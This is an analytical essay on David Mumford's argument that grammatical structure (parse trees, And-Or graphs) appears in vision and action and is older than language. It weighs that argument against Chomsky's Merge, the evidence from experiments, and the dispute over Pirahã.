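# David Mumford's argument that grammar belongs to thought, not only to language

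## Mumford's essay and what he means by grammar

Grammar usually means a language's system for building sentences from words. The mathematician David Mumford (2016), in *Grammar isn't merely part of language*, argued that language is only the most recent place grammar has appeared. A sentence has parts inside parts, with rules about which parts go together. Mumford thinks that what animals see and do is organised in the same way, and that animal brains were handling this structure long before anyone spoke.

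Most mathematicians know Mumford for his work in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations define, which won him the Fields Medal in 1974. His friend Barry Mazur (2025), in *On Numbers and the World*, ranks him first among the makers of that field's moduli spaces. A moduli space is a space in which each point represents one object of some kind, such as one possible shape of triangle. In 1982 Mumford turned to AI, computer vision and neuroscience.

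Mumford posted the essay on 12 October 2016, after reading *The Kingdom of Speech* by the journalist and novelist Tom Wolfe. Most of the book retells a feud between two linguists, Noam Chomsky and Daniel Everett, over whether every human language must have certain grammatical structures. Mumford responded that both men were wrong. He had held the idea that grammar belongs to thought, not only to language, for years. He first met it in a 1984 book by Philip Lieberman, who drew parse trees for bodily movements, and he took his own examples from a talk he gave at a vision workshop in Miami in 2009.

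In *Is There a General Structure for Grammars?*, the summary of that talk, Mumford (2009) noted that linguists had proposed dozens of ways to write grammars down and that vision researchers were now adding theirs. He wanted one simple formalism for all of them and called this "a central problem in modeling intelligence". The talk belonged to pattern theory, a programme that Ulf Grenander and his school at Brown University started in the 1970s. Its followers look for statistical models of every signal the world produces, from images and speech to DNA and prices, and expect the same kinds of pattern to recur across them.

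Mumford expanded the post into chapter 8, "Parse trees are ubiquitous in thinking", of his *Numbers and the World* (2023). He kept the argument and most of the wording but added new kinds of grammar and a requirement that grammars include probabilities.

### Parse trees and agreement

A parse tree is a diagram that divides a whole into parts, and those into smaller parts, down to the smallest units. Mumford starts with a 1929 record of one day's talk by a two-and-a-half-year-old named Helen, who said "for Margaret" in one of her sentences. Those words form a prepositional phrase, which belongs to a larger part of the sentence, and so on up to the whole sentence. The whole sentence is the root of the tree, and the single words are its leaves. Helen could have used "for Margaret" in many other sentences, or replaced it here with "for Daddy".

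But the tree doesn't show how the choice of a word can depend on a word in another sentence. Helen was talking about a cake, and in her next sentence she called it "it". If she had been talking about cookies, the right word would have been "them", though Mumford isn't sure she was old enough to get this right. He draws this dependence as a dotted line across the trees. It is a constraint, a condition that parts must meet together.

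Agreement can also connect distant words within a single sentence. Mumford's example, in its singular version, is "Which problem did you say your professor said she thought was unsolvable?" If "problem" becomes "problems", "was" must become "were", although eight words separate them. The same sentence illustrates recursion, which means placing a structure inside another of the same kind. "Was unsolvable" belongs to a clause inside "she thought", which is inside "your professor said", which is inside "did you say", and a speaker could keep adding layers. Chomsky took such cases as a reason to add rules that transform one tree into another. Mumford thinks the same difficulty comes up in vision, and that brains must therefore have had ways of coping with it before language existed.

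Latin poets freely separated the words of a phrase. Virgil's line "Ultima Cumaei venit iam carminis aetas" is literally "last of-Cumaea has-arrived now of-song age", or "The last age of the Cumaean song has now arrived". "Last age" is split between the first and sixth words, and "of the Cumaean song" between the second and fifth, with the verb and "now" in the middle. Readers regroup the words by their endings, which mark case and gender, so the sentence still has a tree even though its leaves are out of order. In the book, Mumford adds a Siberian Yupik sentence that is one long word meaning "He wants to acquire a big boat", where the leaves are a stem and its suffixes.

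Mumford needs these cases to show that a grammar requires neither words nor parts arranged in a sequence. If it required either, images could not have a grammar, since the parts of a picture have no sequence. Without those two requirements, the notion might extend to images.

### The definition

Having collected what his trees have in common, Mumford proposes that "any structure of this type should be called a grammar". If one combines the wording of the post with that of the book, he has four conditions:

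1. There are parts inside parts, so that inclusion gives a tree.
2. Different parts can fill the same slot.
3. The same part can turn up in many different wholes.
4. The parts have to satisfy constraints, whether between neighbours or at a distance.

Recursion isn't on the list. A face qualifies even though it contains eyes, a nose and a mouth but no smaller faces. Recursion is a large part of what Chomsky and Everett disagreed about, so Mumford is to some extent addressing a different question. That is legitimate, as long as readers don't take his conclusion as a claim about recursion.

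His wording also blurs the difference between a tree and a grammar. You can't tell from a single sentence that its parts are interchangeable, because that depends on which other sentences the language allows. In *Pictorial syntax* (2023), Kevin Lande, a philosopher who defends the idea that pictures can have a grammar, makes the general point that a grammar assigns structures to a whole system of representations, never to one in isolation. So it is best to read Mumford as talking about systems of such structures.

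### Heaps, beads and companies

A heap of sand should not count as having a grammar, but it's hard to see why this definition would exclude it, unless "part" means more than "bit that someone could mark off". You can divide the heap into handfuls and the handfuls into pinches, which gives you a tree, but the grains are almost interchangeable and you could have divided them in many other ways.

Mumford had helped to supply what is missing ten years earlier. Zhu and Mumford (2006), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, treat two pieces of a signal as one larger part only when the pieces occur together significantly more often than chance would predict. They measure the strength of the binding in bits:

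log₂ [ p(A and B) / ( p(A) × p(B) ) ]

Suppose each of two shapes appears in one image in a hundred. If they were independent, they would appear together in one image in ten thousand, and the binding would be zero. If they instead appear together in one image in a thousand, the ratio to chance is 10 and the binding is about 3.3 bits. Zhu and Mumford's classic example, which goes back to Laplace, is the fourteen letters of "Constantinople", which appear in that order far more often in ordinary text than in random strings. Handfuls of sand don't count as parts by this measure, because knowing how the grains lie in one handful barely helps predict how they lie in the next. Zhu and Mumford prefer to model clutter and texture by other means, though they admit that there is no sharp line between texture and structure.

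A string of beads is a more interesting case. If the colours are random, it's just sand in a line. If they go red, red, blue, red, red, blue, then each triple is a real part, the string has two levels below the whole, and it passes. That may sound like a reductio of the definition, but the standard formal definition lets the beads in too. In Chomsky's formulation, a grammar consists of a set of category labels, a set of basic symbols, a start symbol and a set of rewriting rules. Four rules are enough for the beads:

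- S → red A
- A → red B
- B → blue S
- B → blue

This is a regular grammar, the most restricted of Chomsky's four types. Cheap grammars were around before Mumford.

A company also passes. It has divisions, teams and people. It can replace one accountant with another, the same accountant could work elsewhere, and every team needs a manager. Mumford accepts this example, and in the book he lists social groupings, including corporations, families, clans and nations, among the things that have grammatical structure.

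He also lists "is-a" categories, as in "a robin is a bird", which seems to be a mistake by his own standard. A robin isn't part of a bird in the way that a nose is part of a face. "Robin" and "sparrow" are alternatives rather than parts that combine into a bird, so there is nothing for them to agree about. Mumford describes categories as a more abstract extension of the idea, but extending it that far leaves little of his four conditions.

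One possible objection is that the definition is too broad to be informative. The linguist Andrea Moro has made a similar objection to the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller, who sees the same embedding in action as in sentences. Leung (2015) reports in *Syntactic theory is also a metaphor* that Moro thinks the likeness is a metaphor at best, because action has nothing that corresponds to functional categories, which are words and endings like "the", "that" and "-ed" that serve a grammatical function but don't name anything.

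Mumford could accept all of that. He is using "grammar" for a broad category, much as "vehicle" covers both bicycles and ships. But someone who learns that a thing is a vehicle hasn't learnt much about how it works, and it is a mistake to treat a shared label as evidence of a shared mechanism. The mistake is tempting in this case. Coopmans, Kaushik and Martin (2023), in *Hierarchical structure in language and action*, observe that the structural similarity between language and action has led to the suggestion that they rely on the same cognitive and neural resources.

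Lande has a narrower test, based on what grammars are for. A grammar should explain which representations are possible in a system, help explain what they mean, and support models of how anyone produces and interprets them. "I saw the man with the telescope" shows how a tree can matter to meaning, because the speaker used the telescope if "with the telescope" is grouped with "saw", but the man had it if the phrase is grouped with "the man". Beads and companies fail because they don't represent anything, although a person's mental picture of a company might pass. Since Mumford's thesis is about minds, this definition seems to suit his purposes better than his own.

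Mumford later amended his own account. In the book he asks that all grammars be statistical, arguing that constraints are seldom absolute. For example, some faces have eyes unusually close together, and listeners sometimes can't tell whom a pronoun refers to. Zhu and Mumford had already described the method. Each rule for expanding a category gets a probability, and the probabilities for any one category sum to 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all the rules that build it. A rule's probability can be learned from parsed examples by dividing the number of times the rule is used by the total number of expansions of its category.

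Some assignments of probabilities fail because they allow trees to grow forever. If a category A expands into two A's with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4, the A's multiply faster than they stop, and one tree in three never ends.

A grammar with probabilities attached can be shown to be false. It implies how often each structure should occur, and a researcher can draw random samples from it and check whether they look like the world, which is how pattern theorists already judge their models. This is a real improvement, because anyone can draw a tree over a heap of sand, but very few such trees will predict anything. Probabilities don't confine grammar to minds, though, since the staffing of companies has statistics too. They also weaken the fourth condition, because a structure that breaks a rule may now just be rare.

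### The argument, premise by premise

Mumford never sets out his argument in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Any system of structures that meets the four conditions is a grammar.
2. Images and actions meet the conditions.
3. An animal that sees its surroundings, or carries out actions in several steps, must represent this structure in its brain.
4. Animals were seeing and acting long before humans spoke.
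5. So grammar is older than language.

The definition may be unhelpful, but it can't be false, and nobody disputes that animals saw and acted before humans talked. Whether images and actions meet the conditions depends on what "part" means. If any piece counts as a part, they meet them almost automatically, because one can divide anything that has a size or a duration. If parts must occur together more often than chance predicts, the claim becomes empirical, and one can check it by counting. It's plausible, since eyes, for example, tend to appear with noses.

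Mumford's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that animals must represent the structure. This is an empirical claim about brains, and he offers no experiment to support it. He writes "must" as if the difficulty of seeing and acting were enough to prove it. In the post he applies the claim to all mammals, octopuses and many birds. He also refers to "cortical mechanisms", which is odd for octopuses, since they have no cortex. In the book he extends the claim to all animals with senses, which, taken literally, includes flatworms.

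But it's possible to deal with a hierarchy without representing it as one. A digital photograph records a face as a long list of pixel values, with no entry for the nose. A new employee can work for a year at a large company knowing only whom to email, without forming any idea of its divisions. Animals may handle much of what they see and do in this way, and Mumford later conceded something similar about artificial neural networks.

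Mumford also holds that grammar in language is "merely a recent extension of much older grammars" in animal brains. This doesn't follow from the age of those grammars. He would also need to show that language took over the older machinery instead of developing its own. Insects, for example, flew long before birds did, but birds' wings did not evolve from insects' wings.

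## Parse trees in images and actions

Mumford worked on vision for about twenty years, and his best examples of grammar outside language are pictures. One is a photograph of a football match, which he borrows from his collaborator Song-Chun Zhu. The whole picture is the root of the parse tree. It divides into a person in the foreground, the field and the stadium, and each of these divides again. Mumford would continue dividing down to patches of about 3 by 3 pixels, which he compares to phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another.

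A patch of nine pixels with 256 shades of grey could form more than 10²¹ patterns, but nearly all such patches in real photographs are uniform or contain an edge, a bar or a blob. Mumford gets this list from the statistics of image databases and from recordings in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

But much of a picture doesn't break up into neat pieces. When Zhu and Mumford analysed a 300-by-240-pixel photograph, they accounted for about a quarter of it with edges, corners and similar elements. The rest was flat or textured, and they described the texture by its overall statistics rather than the position of each speck.

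Medium-sized groupings come between the patches and the objects. Mumford takes the rules for these groupings from the early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see separate marks as one thing. People group marks that line up, run parallel or mirror each other, even if the marks don't touch. For example, two curves that disappear behind a post at matching angles look like one curve.

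The post is a case of occlusion, in which one object blocks the view of another, and occlusion complicates the tree. In one of Mumford's examples, a man's head covers part of the sky, but viewers see the sky as continuing behind him. So Mumford adds a node for the hidden part of the sky beside the one for the visible part. Zhu and Mumford fill in hidden parts by extending the colours and textures around them. The hidden part is a leaf with no pixels of its own, similar to the question mark in Mumford's tree for Helen's talk, which stands for a subject she left unsaid. With such leaves, the tree describes what a viewer takes to be there, which makes it a better candidate for something inside the viewer's head.

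### The And-Or graph

A grammar has to cover every picture of some kind, whereas a parse tree covers only one. Zhu and Mumford write their grammars as And-Or graphs, in which And-nodes list required parts and Or-nodes list alternatives. In their graph for clocks, the clock is an And-node whose parts are hands, a frame and numbers. The hands and the numbers are Or-nodes, because a clock may have two hands, three or none, and its numbers may be Arabic, Roman or missing. Choosing one branch at each Or-node gives the parse of one clock. Horizontal links record relations between parts, such as the pivot that the hands share.

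The graph also gives every parse a probability:

p = exp(−E) / Z

E is the energy, which works as a penalty: the higher it is, the less probable the parse. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all the parses the graph allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energy has three terms:

E = Σ λᵥ(ωᵥ) + Σ λₜ(αₜ) + Σ λᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ, γᵢⱼ, ρᵢⱼ)

- The first sum covers the Or-nodes in the parse, and ωᵥ is the branch chosen at node v. Zhu and Mumford set this penalty to minus the logarithm of the branch's frequency in the training examples, so rare choices cost more.
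- The second covers the leaves and And-nodes. Here αₜ stands for a part's own attributes, such as its position, size and contrast.
- The third covers linked pairs of parts, vᵢ and vⱼ. γᵢⱼ describes how the two connect and ρᵢⱼ how compatible they are.

With the first term alone, this is an ordinary grammar with a probability for each rule. The third term handles agreement between parts.

In an invented grammar for faces, each face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, chosen from 3 types of eye, 4 noses and 5 mouths. Both eyes come from the same list, so the grammar stores only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 parts, but it can produce 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 180 faces. If the eyes have to match, it can produce 3 × 4 × 5 = 60.

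If the three eye types have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a type-1 eye has an energy of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Two of them have a total energy of about 1.39, and exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5. Adding a link with zero energy if the eyes match and infinite energy if they don't forces them to match. Only matching pairs then contribute to Z, which is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. (Noses and mouths don't change Z, because their probabilities add up to 1.) The chance of two type-1 eyes rises from 0.25 to 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66.

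Mumford wants soft constraints. If the link only reduces the weight of each mismatched pair to a tenth of its original value, Z is 0.442 and the chance that both eyes are type 1 is about 0.57. Strict and soft links both change how often each eye type appears. With strict matching, type-1 eyes fill 66% of the left-eye slots, although their penalty was set for a frequency of 50%. Restoring the original frequencies requires readjusting the penalties after adding the link.

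Zhu and Mumford illustrate the importance of the links with clocks that a program drew at random from a learned graph. When the program used only the Or-node probabilities, the clocks had valid parts in the wrong places. They looked more reasonable once it also matched the relative positions of the parts in real clocks, and better still as it matched relative sizes, the pivot of the hands and which parts contain others. The tree supplied a list of parts, but most of what made the drawings look like clocks came from the links that run across it.

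Zhu and Mumford also report that adding such computer-made examples to the training set improved recognition by 15% in a test with 33 categories of object. This is good evidence that the grammar captures something about objects, but the test was of a computer program, and brains may recognise clocks in some other way.

### Does anything in a picture agree?

Mumford also claims that "identical issues" arise in vision and in his sentence about the professor's unsolvable problem, where a verb agrees with a noun several clauses away. In *Grammar isn't merely part of language* he illustrates this with a picture of a chief whose arm covers part of a teepee. The teepee covers part of a row of trees, whose colour must match on both sides. He compares this chain of objects to the chain of clauses.

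But the two chains have different structures. Each clause in the sentence is part of the one before it, whereas the trees are behind the teepee, not part of it. A plain list (chief, teepee, trees) records this order of depth as well as a tree diagram could.

The matching colours can be explained without a parse tree too. The trees are of the same kind and stand in the same light, so a viewer could group them correctly by linking patches of similar colour and texture. Agreement in English depends on a noun's role in the sentence, not on similarity. In "Which problems did your professor say were unsolvable?", "were" agrees with "problems", which it doesn't look or sound like, rather than with the nearer noun, "professor".

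Similarity can mislead. Zhu and Mumford show a photograph in which a patch of background matches the grey of a man's face, and their program gave him a long nose like Pinocchio's. To reject the nose, a viewer has to know roughly what faces are like. This supports a role for stored knowledge about wholes, though that knowledge could be a template of a face with no further levels.

In the book, Mumford uses a photograph of two of his grandsons in strong sunlight. The light on their faces has to be consistent with their shadows and with the light on the background, and he calls this the "exact effect" in the sentence. But this consistency seems to come from there being only one sun. Once viewers have estimated where the light comes from, they can check each shadow against that estimate separately, whether it belongs to a boy or a lamp post. English works differently, because one plural noun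 doesn't make every noun and verb in the sentence plural.

A better test would keep the visible patches fixed and change only how people group them. Suppose an orange patch is visible on each side of a post. Someone who takes the patches for two ends of one cat should expect more cat behind the post, while someone who takes them for two cats need not. This difference would show that grouping, and not just colour, affects what people expect to be hidden, but it would still involve only one level of grouping. Mumford's examples and the sentence both require carrying information across a gap, which is possible without a grammar.

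### Why images are harder to parse

Words come in a line, so a string of nine words can be cut into two phrases in only eight places. But a program that divides nine pixels between sky and ground has 2⁹ = 512 options, or 510 if each gets at least one pixel. The number of possible splits grows in proportion to the length of a phrase, but exponentially with the number of pixels in a region. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 3,000 digits. In *Submodular Field Grammars* (2018), Friesen and Domingos identified this exponential growth as the main obstacle to parsing images.

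The CYK algorithm, a standard method for parsing sentences, finds and stores the best parse of each short stretch of words, then combines these into parses of longer stretches. A sentence of 20 words has only 210 stretches, and the running time grows with the cube of the sentence's length, which is manageable. The same approach fails for images because they have far too many regions to list.

Earlier programs dealt with this by allowing only certain regions, such as rectangles. Friesen and Domingos allow any shape but assume that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same part. This lets their program find the best way to merge two candidate parses without trying every combination. But the program stops when no further merge improves the parse, which may not be the best one overall, and it handles only grammars without recursion.

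Zhu and Mumford also restrict recursion. A rule that builds a region by adding one patch at a time gives a single parse if the patches are in a line. But in a picture the patches can join in a huge number of orders, each with its own tree, so they avoid such rules and group the region in one step. This restriction is odd in an argument for grammar in vision, since people routinely extend sentences by adding one more piece of the same kind.

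Zhu and Mumford note that human vision activates every level of analysis, from edges to the type of scene, within about 400 milliseconds. That is too fast for an exact search, so the brain must rely on shortcuts, some of which may never produce a complete tree.

### Actions and plans

The idea that action has a grammar is older than Mumford's work on vision. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley argued that behaviour can't be a chain in which each movement triggers the next. According to Language Log's *Ideas and actions*, Lashley found layered organisation in "not only speech, but all skilled acts", and suggested that the layering in syntax came from skilled action. In his 1984 book, Lieberman called his trees for bodily movements "Grammars for Motor Activity" and proposed that the brain mechanisms that make practised movements automatic had helped make syntax possible. Thompson (2011),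 in *The Burden of Syntax*, takes up Lieberman's proposal that these mechanisms are circuits through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and that the circuits order movements, words and perhaps thoughts.

Mumford's example is a school exercise in which a child writes down how to make a peanut butter sandwich. Whatever the child writes, someone can ask for more detail. "Walk to the refrigerator" breaks down into locating it, judging the distance, taking steps while checking for obstacles, and reaching for the handle. These parts are reusable, since people reach for handles in many other tasks, and they must fit together, with each action beginning where the last one ended.

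The child can't win, as Mumford says, but this is also a problem for his argument, because a parse tree has to end in smallest units. If one can always subdivide an action, the number of levels depends on how long the person describing it keeps going. There may well be natural units, such as single movements that a person has practised, but the exercise doesn't show what they are.

Mumford admits that actions have features his trees leave out. One is causality. Twisting the lid causes the jar to open, but a diagram of parts inside parts cannot show this, so he adds arrows for causes. Many actions, such as hunting, also need more than one person. Planning involves actions that may never happen, as well as what other people know and want. His favourite illustration is "James turned out to be not as tall as he thought he was", which requires one height for the real James and another for James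 as he imagined himself. An And-Or graph can represent part of this quite well, with And-nodes for the steps of a plan and Or-nodes for the different ways to carry them out. In *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu use one formalism for images and events, and their program learns the grammar's structure as well as its probabilities.

A deeper problem is whether it matters how the steps of an action are grouped. Grouping matters in language, as in the sentence about the man with the telescope. Coopmans and colleagues argue that language needs a mathematical structure that distinguishes such groupings, and that this structure fits action poorly. For actions they propose a trace monoid, in which order matters for some steps but not others. One has to get the jar out before spreading the peanut butter, but can spread either of two slices first.

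In a monoid, (a then b) then c is the same as a then (b then c). The sandwich comes out the same whether one groups "open the jar" with fetching it or with scooping from it. If that is right, an action can have a tree, but the tree doesn't determine the result the way grouping can determine what a sentence means. The tree might still matter to the person making the sandwich, who has to remember what to do next.

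Some actions seem to be nested inside others. *Revisiting the relation between syntax, action, and left BA44* discusses an example in which someone opens a door, switches on a light and closes the door. Critics of a shared brain mechanism for action and syntax say that anyone can see this structure, whereas the structure of a sentence is hidden. In "The agent who called the actress was happy", the words "the actress was happy" appear together, but the agent is the one who was happy. The door example is weaker evidence of nesting than it seems, because brackets have to close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, but doors and jars don't. One can open the refrigerator, open the jar, close the refrigerator and then close the jar, and one only needs to remember which things are still open.

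### From describing a tree to representing one

Mumford's argument requires brains to build these trees, and a correct description of a scene or an action doesn't show that they do. Coopmans and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that one can draw a tree over any sequence, so researchers need independent evidence that the tree explains something. Thompson similarly argues that conversation requires people to put things in order, but that what it demands of their brains need not match a linguist's theory of sentence structure.

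Udden (2019) reviews how experiments might separate hierarchical from merely sequential processing. This requires a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour, such as interpreting an ambiguous phrase. *Hierarchy in language interpretation* (Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with phrases such as "second blue ball". In a row with a red ball followed by two blue ones, the phrase picks out the middle ball if "second" and "blue" each apply directly to "ball", because that ball is both second and blue. If "second" applies to the unit "blue ball", the phrase picks out the last ball. The participants interpreted such phrases by their hierarchical structure. Their choices are evidence about representation because another grouping would have produced a different answer.

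The evidence in vision is harder to interpret. Recordings from the primary visual cortex support Mumford's "phonemes", but those are only the lowest level of his parse tree. Gestalt figures show that people fill in hidden contours, which takes grouping but perhaps not several levels of it. In experiments on what psychologists call scene grammar, researchers can put an object where it doesn't belong, such as a pot on a bathroom floor, and measure how long people take to find it. A delay would show that people know where pots usually are, but they could know this from a long list of which objects go with which places, without using a parse tree.

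Zhu and Mumford cite evidence that only 5 to 10% of the input to the relay cells between the eye and the cortex comes from the retina, and that much of the rest comes back from the cortex. This fits a system in which a guess about the whole helps to identify the parts, as when their program finds two wheels and predicts a bicycle frame between them, but it also fits many other systems with feedback. They also cite experiments in which people detected types of scene and object as fast as they detected simple local patterns. Their grammar can accommodate this because a program may match any node directly to the image without first finding its parts. But if people can recognise a face without first finding the eyes and nose, recognising it is no evidence that they built a parse tree.

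Evidence that viewers reuse parts would support the idea of parse trees in images. People could learn a set of invented objects, each made of two parts, with each part made of two pieces. They would then judge new objects that all had the same number of familiar pieces. Some would keep the old parts intact, while others would regroup the pieces. If people found the objects with intact parts easier to judge, even when every pair of neighbouring pieces was equally familiar, the result would be hard to explain without a middle level between the pieces and the whole object.

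Researchers can interfere with actions directly. Suppose a mouse has learned to press a left lever twice and then a right lever twice. If the sequence is a chain, each press triggers the next, and blocking one should disrupt everything after it. If the mouse has grouped the presses into two pairs, it might lose one left press and still start the right pair normally, or give up the left pair as a unit and go straight to the right. Xin Jin and collaborators manipulated elements of learned action sequences and found that the sequences had a hierarchical organisation, according to a blog post from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (2020). The blogger sees a "striking resemblance" to Chomsky's trees but admits that the researchers, "with good reasons", don't go that far. The interpretation also assumes that the manipulation affects only genuine units of behaviour.

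This is closer to the evidence Mumford needs than anything in his own chapter, because it concerns how an animal organises an action, not just how an observer can describe it. *Syntax at Hand* also reports support for a syntax that language and action partly share. It compares grabbing a cup to a verb with a subject and an object. But a flat list can also hold an agent, an action and an object, so this comparison doesn't show a hierarchy. Even for the mouse, a hierarchy meets only one of Mumford's four conditions. To show that the parts of the mouse's sequence are reusable, researchers would have to teach it a new sequence containing the old left-left pair and see whether it learns that sequence faster than one that splits the pair.

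## Chomsky, Everett and the origin of grammar

Even if mice turned out to reuse parts of their lever sequences, Chomsky would probably not conclude that they have grammar. He uses the word for something much narrower than Mumford does, and he thinks only humans have it.

Chomsky, like Mumford, ties grammar to thought, although the title of Mumford's post, *Grammar isn't merely part of language*, suggests that his opponents separate the two. Chomsky and his co-authors treat language as a computation inside one person's mind, and speaking and signing as ways of expressing the results. He and Mumford disagree about which kinds of thought have grammar and which species have those thoughts.

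### Merge

*Pirahã culture and grammar* (Everett, 2009) quotes a 2007 email in which Chomsky defined universal grammar as "the true theory of the genetic component" behind learning and using language. His universal grammar isn't a list of features that all languages share.

Chomsky used to fill that component with elaborate rules. *Human language evolution* explains why his school gave them up: nothing so complicated could have evolved in the 100,000 to 200,000 years it allows for language. It replaced them with a single operation, Merge, which takes two items and makes a set of them:

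Merge(a, b) = {a, b}

In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and colleagues (2014) build "ate the apples" in two steps. Merging "the" with "apples" gives {the, apples}, and merging "ate" with the result gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Since Merge can always apply to its own output, there is no longest sentence.

Merge can also take an item from inside a set it has already built. For example, it can take "what" from {boys, {eat, what}} and form {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. People pronounce this as "what boys eat" and leave the second "what" silent, but the word is still both the question word and the object of "eat".

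This changes the analysis of Mumford's sentence about the professor's unsolvable problem. On Chomsky's account, a silent copy of "which problem" sits directly before "was", so the noun and verb that agree are adjacent and only seem far apart. The silent copy resembles Mumford's hidden patch of sky, since both are leaves of the parse tree that nobody hears or sees. But "which problem" has a role in two places in the sentence, while the sky behind a man's head is in only one place in the image.

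Mumford's post criticises *The mystery of language evolution* (Hauser, Yang and colleagues, 2014), a review that Chomsky co-wrote. The review has a good example of why linguists represent sentences as trees: "Instinctively, eagles that eat swim." "Instinctively" describes "swim", although "eat" is closer, and this stays true however many words one adds after "eat". The review uses "recursion" to mean the procedure that generates such structures, not the pattern of a clause within a clause. Much of the quarrel over Pirahã comes from this difference in meaning.

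In 2002 Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion, together with its links to meaning and sound, is the only part of language unique to both humans and language. They said this implies that no other animal and no other domain of human thought should have anything comparable, but Mumford denies both predictions.

Mumford also complains that the review ignores Lieberman's grammars for movement. Chomsky and his co-authors did answer Lieberman's view soon afterwards in *Language* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2015), using a pair of sentences. In "He said John ordered sushi", "he" can't be John, but in "While he was holding pasta, John ordered sushi", he can. "He" comes first both times, so the rule must depend on the sentence's tree structure. This is a good argument against the idea that language is learned as a chain of associations, but Mumford isn't proposing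 that. He thinks actions have trees too, so he would have to explain why this rule about pronouns has no obvious counterpart in actions.

### How recent is it?

Bolhuis and colleagues date the language faculty to about 70,000 to 100,000 years ago. Anatomically modern humans appeared about 200,000 years ago, but the earliest undisputed symbolic objects are pierced shell beads from around 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from around 80,000. They also point out that a child from any population can learn any language, which suggests that the faculty hasn't changed since it appeared.

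This is weak evidence for a late start. Beads show that people had symbols by a certain date, but people may have talked long before they made anything durable. The children's ability suggests that the faculty is older than the separation of today's populations, but doesn't show how much older. Chomsky had been more cautious a few months earlier in the review, where he and his co-authors wrote that we know nothing about when the machinery of syntax evolved, although they thought it was probably after our split from the Neanderthals.

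The simplicity of Merge doesn't settle the matter either. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that an operation can be indivisible without having come from a single mutation. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that nothing justifies splitting Merge into separate steps, though they agree that language as a whole evolved in many. Martins and Boeckx seem to me more convincing, because an operation that is either present or absent can still depend on preconditions that developed gradually.

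Mumford doesn't need to dispute the date, since he also thinks language is recent. His argument depends on Merge having been a late change to old machinery for handling trees, and a late date is compatible with that.

### The Pirahã dispute

Everett has spent more than six years among the Pirahã, a group of about 800 hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã* (2005), he claimed that their language has no numbers, colour terms or embedding, and that the cause is cultural. He says the Pirahã make assertions only about what they or someone alive in their lifetime has witnessed. Embedded clauses mostly carry old information and don't assert anything, so they have no use in a culture where every sentence is meant to be an assertion.

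Everett himself once found embedding in Pirahã. In his 1983 thesis, he analysed the suffix "-sai" as turning a clause into a noun, roughly as "-ing" does in "his making arrows". He later decided that it marks old information, partly because it can appear on two clauses in a row, which leaves no main clause for either to belong to. Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues defended the earlier analysis in *Pirahã Exceptionality* (2009), and added that most of the language's supposed oddities also occur in languages whose speakers have no such cultural restriction.

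They also argued that Pirahã would be recursive in Chomsky's sense even without embedded clauses, because any three-word sentence, such as "Bill played accordion", requires applying Merge to its own output. This answers the objection from Pirahã, but by the same standard vision can be recursive too. A vision program that joins two eyes and then joins the pair to a nose also applies an operation to its own output. To exclude vision, Chomsky's side needs a further requirement, such as that the process have no limit.

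The best data come from Futrell, Stearns and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã*. They searched 17 stories (1,149 sentences, 6,830 words) and found no unambiguous case of a sentence inside a sentence or a noun phrase inside a noun phrase. They could describe the whole collection with a regular grammar, the same type that was enough for the string of beads.

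But the collection is small. Nested possessives like "the woman's sister's husband" occur only 1.6 times per thousand sentences in English phone conversations. At that rate one would expect about 1.8 in the Pirahã stories, with a 16% chance of finding none. The absence of "or" from the stories is stronger evidence, since at the English rate one would expect about 13 phrases joined by it.

It is also hard to decide where Pirahã sentences end. The original transcriptions had 745 sentences, and the new total of 1,149 reflects the judgement of Everett, one of the paper's authors. In one story, a man reports that a foreign woman was there, and then comes "began dreaming" with no subject. If this is one sentence, he dreamed that she was there, and Pirahã has embedding. If it's two, he just left out "I". Futrell and colleagues prefer two, since Pirahã speakers leave out 22% of subjects anyway. On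 the other hand, the verb "gá", which Everett now translates as "speak", comes before reported speech in 183 of its 191 uses. One would expect this if it meant "say" and the reported words were part of its sentence. Futrell and colleagues call their findings tentative, which seems right, since Everett's claim is plausible but these stories can't prove it.

Chomsky thinks it wouldn't matter for universal grammar if Everett were right. He compares the Pirahã, as Everett describes them, to an imagined community whose members only ever crawl, from which we would learn nothing about the genetics of walking. Everett replies that no language could then count for or against universal grammar. Both have a point, because people can have an ability that their language doesn't use, but a theory that fits every possible language gets no support from the languages we have.

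One could instead ask whether Pirahã speakers can learn a language that has embedding. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolfe?*, Everett calls it "a wacko claim" that their success would make his findings irrelevant. Their success would show that they can handle recursion, but not whether that ability belongs to language or to thought in general. On this question, Everett is much closer to Mumford than Mumford suggests.

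### Everett on recursion in thought

Mumford says that Chomsky and Everett are both wrong. But Everett's own thesis (2010) is that recursion is "a general property of human cognition" that languages can use but don't have to. In 2009 he gave the example of a Pirahã story about a dream. Five lines are about a Brazilian woman, and then the speaker moves on to papayas and bananas. The lines fall into two groups by topic, though no grammatical device marks the break. Everett calls these recursive groupings "of ideas rather than sentences".

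The story is better evidence of hierarchy than of recursion, since a story can have two topics without containing another story. Still, Everett is saying that thought has structure that grammar may or may not show, and that is half of Mumford's thesis. The other half is about animals, and Everett's statement covers only humans.

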